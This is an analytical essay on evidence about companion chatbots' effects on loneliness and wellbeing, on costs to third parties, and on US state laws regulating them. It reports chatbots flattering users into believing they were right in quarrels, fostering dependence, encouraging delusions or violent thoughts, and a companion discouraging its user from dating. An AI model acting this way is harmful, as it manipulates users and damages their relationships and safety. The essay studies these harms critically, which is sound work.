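*Optimising for Flourishing* points out a different limit of the randomized comparison, which is that the trial had no group that abstained. If four weeks of chatting had made all 981 people slightly lonelier, the groups would still have looked alike. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), adds a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and three months of usage data from about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Those people chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the same problem of interpretation arises.

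### Relief in the moment and loneliness over weeks

Short experiments have found that chatbots can relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a companion chatbot did so about as well as another person. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes the comparison conditions, which used 15-minute conversations. A friendly, empathetic chatbot had the biggest effect, a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and one that the researchers had told to be useless had none. The relief therefore came from something in the replies, not just from typing.

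In a longer experiment in the same series, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 each day for a week. One of the researchers wrote in To Vima that those who talked to a companion every day reported an average drop of 16 points. This is a large effect, but participants who rate their loneliness every day while using a friendly chatbot can probably guess what the researchers hope to find. Daily ratings are also better at measuring passing feelings than whether someone has friends.

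In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relief accumulates with daily use. For two weeks, first-year university students texted every day with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted with a first-year student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15 (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

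Only the students who texted another student, a stranger, became less lonely. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students felt less bad immediately after texting either a person or the chatbot, Sam, but Sam's users ended the study as lonely as the students who wrote a sentence in a journal. A user could therefore feel better after each evening's chat and still be no less lonely two weeks later. Whether Sam was worth using depends on the alternative, since a lonely student may not have a stranger willing to text.

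*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* also found no lasting effect. Its 183 participants spent at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika or playing word games, and the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with about 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 66th percentile. The result makes a large effect on the average participant unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

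Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. This correlation is a reasonable clue about who is most affected, but it does not establish cause. It also does not show whether the effect is bad, because the measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike.

The largest experiment is the most discouraging. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. This is the comparison Tappin asks for. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and led them to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts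 the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that they found the conversations pleasant but spent less time with friends and family.

Before the experiment began, the researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking through a problem every day might help people solve it, or it might keep them dwelling on it. Feeling supported might make people more sociable, or the chatbot might replace company. The results fit the more negative explanation in both cases.

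The experiment is so large that a statistically significant effect could be too small for most participants to notice. According to the plan, 8,000 completed responses would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the assigned task. Thinking about one's troubles every day for a month could lower a person's mood even if they wrote in a notebook instead, and the control group had no such task. Participants reported their own compliance, and the researchers never saw the conversations. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, unlike many of the users critics worry about.

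Some products made for wellbeing have had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of an AI app for students at several institutions. Students used the app about 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two, and their loneliness fell faster over the semester than the control group's. High engagement alone is therefore not evidence of harm.

The control group in that trial also became less lonely, presumably because students make friends as the semester goes on. Without a control group, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from the app. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to an AI chatbot, but the decline alone does not show how much the chatbot contributed.

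### What surveys of existing users add

Trials rarely last more than a month, and most of their participants did not choose to use a companion chatbot. Surveys can reach people who have used one for years, but it is harder to tell from a survey whether chatbot use affects wellbeing or the reverse.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who used it more intensively reported higher wellbeing. But those who named companionship as their main reason for using it reported wellbeing about half a standard deviation lower than other users. They also tended to have smaller social networks, so many of them may have been unhappy before they started using the app.

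Most of the same researchers then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). They looked at how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. None of the three had a significant direct association with wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start and chatbot use at the end.

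They did find small indirect associations. People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and those who were more engaged a year later reported lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives indirect associations of −0.02 to −0.03. For intensity, someone who started one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later by this route. The *p*-values ranged from 0.025 to 0.048, close to the usual cutoff of 0.05.

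Zhang and colleagues also found that more engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. They interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured all three in the second survey, so it is unclear which came first. If a woman's closest friends moved away in the spring, by summer she might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more. Her answers would fit the displacement theory even though the chatbot wasn't the reason she saw fewer people.

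The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the site where the researchers had recruited them. But those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively at the start, and had reported lower wellbeing, than the original group as a whole.

Survey attrition can create an association between chatbot use and wellbeing even when the chatbot has no effect. Suppose half of heavy users and half of light users feel better after a year, but the heavy users who feel better lose interest in surveys about chatbots and drop out. Heavy users would then appear less likely than light users to feel better.

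| Users at the start | Feel better and respond | Feel worse and respond | Respondents who feel worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heavy users | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 67% |
| 100 light users | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50% |

Heavy use now looks harmful, but a different pattern of dropout could make a harmful chatbot look harmless. Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction that estimates each person's chance of returning, based on data from the first survey, and adds a term for it to the analysis. They acknowledge that this cannot remove bias from things they did not measure. With associations as small as 0.02 or 0.03, a little remaining bias could account for the whole result.

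Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts instead of using surveys. They compared 1,984 Replika users with three larger groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI assistants. They matched the groups on past posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, then used software to classify posts from the year before and the year after each Replika user first posted in a Replika forum.

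The share of posts expressing loneliness rose 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the other groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose 0.6 to 1.4 points more. The relative differences sound more alarming (63% to 106% for loneliness and 28% to 52% for suicidal thoughts) because few posts express either.

Matching people on their posting history does little to account for recent events in their lives. A man who joins a Replika forum the week after his wife dies may have the same posting history as a man whose wife is alive. One of the 18 companion users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost his girlfriend before he chose a Character.AI celebrity who reminded him of her. The researchers also collected people's entire Reddit histories, so some of the increase may come from posts in the Replika forums themselves, where loneliness is a natural topic.

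In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in users' descriptions of their experiences, drawing on 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They found that users more often linked companions to disruption in their daily lives when the companions acted as coaches or guardians. This is a good reason not to look for problems only in romantic chatbots. But people post when they have something to tell, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how common these problems are or whether chatbots caused them.

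### Suicide, delusions and other rare harms

An average can hide serious harm to a very small number of users. Suppose a month of chatbot use triggers a severe crisis in one user in 10,000. The French experiment assigned about 6,200 people to talk to an AI tool, so there is about a 54% chance that none of them would have such a crisis. If one did, researchers could not tell from a single case whether the chatbot caused it. Even well-run trials of this size are therefore almost useless for measuring rare harms.

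In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, a figure cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users (1,500 per million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% (700 per million) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

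Small error rates can greatly distort estimates of rare events. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one in every 1,000 users who were not suicidal, about 1,000 of the 1,500 cases per million users would be false. The method could also miss people who hide their plans.

Even a perfect count of these conversations would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. People have suicidal thoughts and psychotic episodes without chatbots, and some now tell ChatGPT about them, as others phone a helpline. If ChatGPT persuaded more desperate people to confide in it and then seek help, the rate of suicidal conversations would rise even though fewer people died.

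A steady rate would not show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If ChatGPT pushed another 20 users per million into suicidal planning, the rate would rise from 0.150% to 0.152%. OpenAI rounds the figure to two decimal places, which would hide this increase, even though it would mean thousands of people across hundreds of millions of users.

Individual conversations provide another kind of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that emerging research suggests chatbots may interact with existing mental illness, for example by encouraging delusional thinking, and that journalists have described isolated cases. If a man tells a chatbot that his neighbors are spying on him and it helps him look for proof, the transcript shows that the chatbot behaved badly, regardless of the statistics. It does not show whether he would have recovered with a better chatbot, or how many other people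 have had similar conversations. Bereaved families have asked courts to decide such questions.

OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty with data from its A/B tests. If signs of psychosis became more common among one version's users than the other's, the difference between the versions would be the likely cause. OpenAI A/B tested the flattering GPT-4o update before releasing it, but its two posts about the update report no such comparison.

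### The same model, more and less eager for company

Even clear evidence that chatbots harm people would not show that training for engagement caused the harm. The French participants chose their own tools, and the experiment did not compare one tool with another. If talking daily about one's feelings has the same effect with any chatbot, removing every engagement signal from training would leave users no better off. To attribute harm to optimization, researchers need to compare the same model before and after a company makes it more engaging.

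Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained a "steering vector" for one of Meta's Llama models. A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding this one made the model seek a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They varied the vector's strength to produce five versions of the model.

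They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks, with a 5-to-10-minute conversation every weekday about either personal and emotional matters or British politics. The topic was also assigned at random. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones, using scales from 0 to 100 except where it gives standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold versions |
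|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to +0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to +0.10) |

People got used to the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first, so most of the difference in appeal disappeared within a month. A company that chose a model after a short test would overestimate how much people would later enjoy its warmth. Meta's seven-day tests would have covered only the start of this decline. Attachment did not fade in the same way, as sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month and grew faster with the warm versions.

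Yet a month of chatbot warmth had no measurable effect on mental health. Given the range around the estimate for emotional health, the average harm is unlikely to be much larger than 0.05 standard deviations. If users wanted more of the warmth but gained nothing lasting from it, they probably lost whatever else they would have done with those 10 minutes a day, which is a small loss.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. They found it in 23% of participants. But they sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and chance alone would put about a quarter of people in each, so the 23% figure by itself is weak evidence of dependence. Comparing the randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold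 one, about one more showed the pattern. When people discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, there was one more for every 11.

The topic also had a small effect. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. This seems to conflict with the French results, although the British comparison was not random and an effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation could be consistent with both results.

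The warm versions are a reasonable proxy for an engaging chatbot. Participants found moderate warmth more engaging than coldness or extreme warmth, so a company choosing among the five versions by engagement would have picked a moderately warm one. By Kirk and colleagues' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's default to that level of warmth.

But the experiment could not test the effect critics fear most, that a warmer chatbot will cut into users' sleep and time with friends, because participants talked for a set time on set days. The researchers also monitored participants' welfare throughout, which makes a severe crisis less likely than in ordinary use. And they changed the model's style directly, whereas a model that a company trains on users' reactions may learn other ways to keep people talking, including some that work only on vulnerable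 users.

Other studies have done parts of the missing experiment. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on user approval and compared them with the originals, but the users were simulated. Meta compared successive chatbot versions on real users but reported no measure of wellbeing.

A company could measure how engagement training affects users' wellbeing fairly cheaply. It could keep a random group of users on the version from before a round of engagement training, give another group the new version, and let both use it as much as they liked for six months. It could then ask everyone in both groups, including those who had quit, about loneliness, sleep and time with friends. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 39,000 responses from each group. Few universities could recruit that many people, but a company with millions of users could do it as part of its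 ordinary testing.

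## Costs that fall on people other than the user

A chatbot company has a contract with the user but not with her husband, her children or the hospital that treats her after a breakdown. Any cost they bear is not included in the subscription price, so it is an externality in the strict sense. The table groups the harms that critics attribute to chatbots according to who bears them.

| Who bears the cost | What they lose | Does a price reflect it? | Evidence |
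|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Sleep, money, peace of mind | Partly, if she foresees the harm and can leave | Many studies, mixed results |
| Family, partners and friends | Her time and care | No, though they can complain to her | Experiments on users' contact with others, but no measure of what others lose |
| People she has quarreled with | An apology | No | Experiments on what users intend to do |
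| Victims of a user's violence | Health or life | No, unless a court awards damages | Individual cases and a few users' chat logs |
| Schools and health services | Staff time and money | No | Surveys of professionals, but no estimate of the cost |
| Society at large | Trust and civic life | No | Theory |

Lost business does not belong in the table. If a user replaces her therapist with a cheaper chatbot, the therapist loses a fee, but the user keeps the money. Economists treat this as a transfer, even if the loss ruins the therapist financially.

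### Advice that discourages an apology

If someone asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel with a friend and it flatters her, the friend may wait longer for an apology. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026.

The researchers first checked how readily 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, take the user's side. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's behavior 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which probably means 48 percentage points. But this comparison leaves out replies that took no clear stance, and the median model took a clear stance on only 885 of the questions.

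Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, people imagined themselves on one side of a dispute adapted from Reddit, where readers had judged that side to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covered the live conversations and one of the other two experiments.

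| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right, flattery compared with criticism | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the friendlier tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. People who imagined a dispute also wrote to the other person, and 50% apologized or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism.

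The experiments compared flattery with disapproval, not with having no chatbot. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". On a seven-point scale, willingness to repair the relationship was roughly 4.4 after flattery and 4.9 after disapproval. If people who had consulted nobody would have scored 4.9, flattery accounts for the whole difference, but if they would have scored 4.4, flattery had no effect and disapproval made people more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot and found that an ordinary chatbot moderated people's leanings, but they tested this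 on set problems instead of real quarrels.

Not everyone in a quarrel owes an apology. The live experiment deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably in the right, and a disapproving chatbot may have persuaded them to apologize. The experiment also measured only what participants intended to do just after the chat, not what they did, and the researchers didn't ask the other person in each conflict.

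Even so, this is the most direct evidence that something users like can harm other people. In the live experiment, people rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the flattering chatbot than to the disapproving one. A company that chose between the two based on return visits would pick the flattering one, whose users were less willing to make up.

### Time that used to go to other people

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the common assistants, and participants earned up to $40 a week for complying.

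The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. According to the paper's abstract, they also spent more time socializing, but the average increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). The gap between the groups did widen over the two weeks. Broader wellbeing did not change. About 86% of the two-week group finished the study, against 74% of the one-day group. This difference could have biased the comparison, but an analysis that adjusted for the dropouts gave similar results.

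About 84% of these people used ChatGPT chiefly for productivity rather than company, and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. If ChatGPT replaces such requests because it is useful, a company could remove every engagement signal from its training without bringing those requests back. The amount of time people usually spent on AI each day also made no difference to how much their loneliness fell, which counts against the view that each extra hour does extra damage.

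Lost contact isn't always a cost to the other person. A grandmother may love being asked for a recipe, but a colleague who has explained the same spreadsheet four times may be glad that the user now asks ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the users, not the people they might otherwise have asked.

Evidence on personal conversations points the same way. Participants in the French experiment ate extra dinners alone. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, though it is unclear which came first. The same researchers make the clearest argument for an externality, which is that relationships are reciprocal, so a user who turns from a friend to a chatbot deprives the friend of company as well.

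When a user spends time with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses less than the full value of the user's company, because he can do something else. Suppose a woman spends an hour with her companion chatbot instead of phoning her brother. The call would have been worth $8 to him, but he watches a film worth $6 to him instead, so the external cost is $2. The same calculation would apply if she went running instead, and nobody proposes to charge shoe companies for that loss. He can also complain to her, and if she cares about him, she will already have given his loss some weight. The case against the chatbot is stronger if she meant to phone him but got drawn into another hour of chat, because the overuse then harms them both and neither wanted it.

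Chatbots may also affect the time that people still spend together. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which uncritical affirmation from AI made later human interactions feel like more effort. Participants also reported less satisfaction with their social lives. Users may find friends who disagree with them more tiring, although this result, too, comes from the users and not their friends.

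Some AI companions openly compete with other people for the user. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, describe a Replika user whose companion repeatedly said it preferred that the user not date anyone else. They hypothesize that such jealousy could come from companies' pursuit of engagement or from training data with many examples of jealous lovers, and leave both hypotheses for others to test.

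### Violence and public costs

The chatbot equivalent of Pigou's alcohol-related policing would be a crime that a user would not have committed without a chatbot's encouragement. Knox and colleagues mention a man whose AI companion encouraged him to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. JCOTS cites a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users expressed thoughts of violence toward others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers studied people who already reported severe harm, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary users, and it doesn't show how many of the 19 acted on those thoughts.

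In an American Psychological Association survey that JCOTS cites, 39% of psychologists reported patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% reported patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. Either habit could raise or lower costs for health services. A patient who arrives with a wrong diagnosis takes up more of the psychologist's time, but one who seeks help early because of a chatbot may need less treatment.

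There seems to be no published estimate of what chatbots cost public services. If a year of chatbot use put 100 of every million users in hospital who would otherwise have stayed well, and the public paid $15,000 for each stay, the cost would be $1.5 million per million users, or $1.50 per user. If chatbots also kept 60 other users per million out of hospital, the net cost would fall to 60 cents per user. Nobody knows how many people fall into either group, and chatbots could just as easily save the public money. The cost to schools would be harder to study, because budgets are unlikely to list separately the time counselors spend with pupils who won't stop using companion apps.

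### Can people get trapped by each other's use?

Social media can impose a different cost on outsiders by making it unpleasant to stay away. In an invented example, a student and her friends all dislike an app, but anyone who leaves while the others stay misses jokes and party invitations. The table shows how well off she is in each case, in dollars a week.

| | Her friends use the app | Her friends stay off it |
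|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −2 | −1 |
| She stays off it | −5 | 0 |

If a user's friends are on the app, she does better by using it too. Her friends face the same choice, so in this example they all use it and each loses $2 a week, when each would lose nothing if they all stayed off. Each person who joins makes staying off worse for the rest, and none of them compensates the others for that. Her daily use is therefore not evidence that the app benefits her.

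Researchers can look for such a trap by asking a user how much she would need to be paid to quit alone, and how much if all her friends quit too. In the example, she would want at least $3 a week to quit alone, because quitting would leave her that much worse off. If everyone quit together, she would be $2 better off, so she would be willing to pay for that to happen.

With a companion chatbot, the two answers should usually be close together, because a user who leaves Replika doesn't miss out on social events. Some social pressure even discourages use. One companion user whom Eom and colleagues interviewed received death threats after posting a screenshot of a conversation. Such stigma makes people hide their use more than it makes them feel left out. The trap is more plausible for assistants at school or work, where someone may use one mainly because her classmates do, but that pressure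 comes from grades and deadlines, not from training for engagement. Companies could also add network effects to chatbots, and Meta's shareable characters are a step in that direction.

A weaker trap could still form if chatbots replace time with friends. If half of a woman's friends spend their evenings with chatbots, she has fewer people to call, so a chatbot becomes a better option for her too. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Putnam's work on civic life, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a widespread move from people to AI companions could weaken the networks and trust that communities depend on. Knox and colleagues add that people would influence each other less and AI systems would influence them more. Neither paper tests these ideas. Testing them would be hard because a trial that assigns chatbots to scattered individuals cannot detect a change that appears only when most of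 a town uses them.

### The dispute over the word "externality"

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* is about users, although its title suggests a study of bystanders. Eom and colleagues held their 20 interviews in November 2025. Some participants described companions that introduced sexual or violent material unprompted, and one had nightmares afterward. Others objected to the safety features. One felt punished when ChatGPT's tone changed in response to an emotional message. Another described a companion lost in a model update as "ripped out of my arms".

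Participants mostly managed these risks themselves, for example by withholding their real names or reminding themselves that they were talking to a program. Some who complained said that the companies blamed them. One said that a lead developer responded to complaints in a user forum by suggesting that users must have said something to prompt the unwanted behavior. Participants wanted neither a ban nor an unregulated market, and several supported age limits but disagreed about how to enforce them. Eom and colleagues conclude that companies profit from emotional engagement and bear little of the resulting harm, which they call an "externalization of harm". They recruited only from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, so they probably heard too little from people who had given up on companions.

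An economist would object that all these people are customers and that none of their problems requires a third party. A companion that keeps sending unwanted sexual messages is a defective product, and customers can take their money elsewhere, as one participant did by leaving Nomi. Dependence that a user recognizes but can't control is an internality. The loss of a companion in an update resembles what economists call hold-up, in which a supplier changes the terms after a customer has invested too much in the relationship to leave easily.

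Defenders of the broader use of "externality", which includes harm to the user, can reply that her contract gives her very little control. She can't negotiate its terms, may get no answer to a complaint, and often can't move her companion to another company. They can argue that the harm therefore falls on someone with no power to refuse it, as a brickmaker's smoke does on the neighbors.

This reply is right about bargaining, but kettle buyers don't negotiate with manufacturers either. Competition protects them because they can see that a kettle leaks and choose another brand. It protects chatbot users less well when harm builds up slowly, or when leaving means losing a character they have spent years shaping. The interviews fit this explanation, since participants who were less attached to one platform were more willing to switch, especially if they could take their chat history with them.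 The problem is real, but it comes from poor information and high switching costs, and calling it an externality makes it harder to see that letting users move their data might help.

Classing a cost as an externality also affects the size of any charge. Suppose late-night chat costs a user $3 in lost sleep, and she foresees $2 of it when she decides to stay up. Her decision leaves out only the remaining $1. A regulator who classed the lost sleep as an externality would count all $3 and charge too much.

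Children do not fit the distinction between users and third parties well. JCOTS cites a 2025 survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. A 13-year-old user is poorly placed to judge the terms she accepts, and the parent who might have refused them may not know that the app is on her phone. The harm to her is not an externality in the textbook sense, but it would be a mistake to treat her as a consumer who can judge her own interests.

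### What outsiders gain

A correct charge has to subtract the benefits to other people. A man may worry less about his widowed father if the father talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and a user's friends may get fewer late-night calls. If a chatbot helps someone through a bad month while she waits for a therapist, the health service may save money. Her own relief is also valuable, particularly where human care is scarce, but it isn't an external benefit because she already considers it when deciding to use the chatbot.

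The evidence for these savings is as thin as the evidence for public costs. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions in which depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. The type of chatbot also matters, including to parents. In a test of simulated or real adolescent mental health emergencies, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, while companion chatbots did so only 22%.

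Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than either having no companion or having a better-designed one, and they do not weigh that harm against benefits to other people. This is a sensible way to look for design flaws. It cannot set a charge, which depends on the net effect on outsiders of one more hour of use. That effect may differ greatly between users, as in this example with invented figures:

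| Effect on others of one more hour | User with a family at home | User who lives alone and has few visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Company that others lose | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| Added public cost | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Relief to relatives | $0.00 | −$0.25 |
| Public money saved | −$0.05 | −$0.15 |
| Net external cost | $0.55 | −$0.30 |

The right charge for the first user is 55 cents an hour, while the second should get a subsidy of 30 cents an hour. A uniform charge at the average, about 12 cents, would barely discourage the first user and would make the second pay for something that helps the people around him.

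## Disclosure duties and limits on design

To reduce harms such as lost sleep, lawmakers can require a company to give users notices, forbid a feature or a way of talking, or require the company to test its chatbot and report the results. A notice works only if it changes what users do, while a limit on design changes the chatbot whether or not users pay attention. Testing and reporting give regulators information, which could include what a company trained its chatbot to maximize. American states began mainly with notices and suicide protocols, but in September and October 2026 California and New York adopted much more detailed rules on design.

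### What the state laws have in common

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. JCOTS counts 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July, presumably because it includes narrower laws, such as those on mental health chatbots.

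All twelve laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Ten also impose duties toward minors, which generally include parental controls and reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximize engagement. The exceptions were Rhode Island and New York, and New York has since passed a second law. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time. Five, including Colorado's, cover almost any chatbot that simulates conversation.

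The focus on minors has a political cause as well as an economic one. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against burdensome state AI laws. It set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money, though the law firm Nelson Mullins notes that an executive order can't preempt state law the way an act of Congress can. The order exempted child safety protections, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. The economic cause is that children's choices are the least reliable guide to their own interests. But JCOTS also found documented emotional harm among adults, and most of the limits on engagement don't protect them.

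Congress has considered several bills of its own. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute in Washington, describes their status in August. In June, the House had passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety with some chatbot provisions. In April, a Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require age verification. The CHATBOT Act would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. None of these had become law, and in late October the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

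### California's second attempt

California enacted its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, on October 13, 2025. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it requires operators to have a suicide protocol, disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind minors to take breaks and prevent chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit images. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reported that Newsom thought this might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots. Connecticut has since enacted a rule of much the same form.

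Newsom signed a replacement, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, sets four defaults for users under 18. The chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. It may not send push notifications. A session may last at most an hour, and a child may spend at most two hours a day across all of one company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

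The time limits are looser than they appear. The law sets no minimum break between sessions, so a child could apparently start a new one immediately. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on one app can switch to another company's app. A child who used Character.AI for 93 minutes a day, Public Citizen's high figure for average use, would never reach the daily limit. The limit mainly affects the heaviest users, who are probably the right ones to target.

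Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. Two of them bear directly on engagement:

- "Discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently."
- "Using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context."

Others include simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

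These duties begin on July 1, 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's protections for known minors but sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so the break reminders for minors seem likely to lapse for six months before their replacement starts.

### New York and Colorado

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans 12 "unsafe AI companion features" for minors and covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, including a general assistant. One clause prohibits features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", and another prohibits those that "generate outputs that optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails".

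The engagement clause is weaker than it looks because it covers a chatbot's outputs, while the company optimizes for engagement when it trains the model or chooses which version to release. The clause also applies only where engagement overrides a guardrail, so it restricts a company with few guardrails less. Meta's tests, in which each new version had to raise engagement while passing safety screens, would probably comply.

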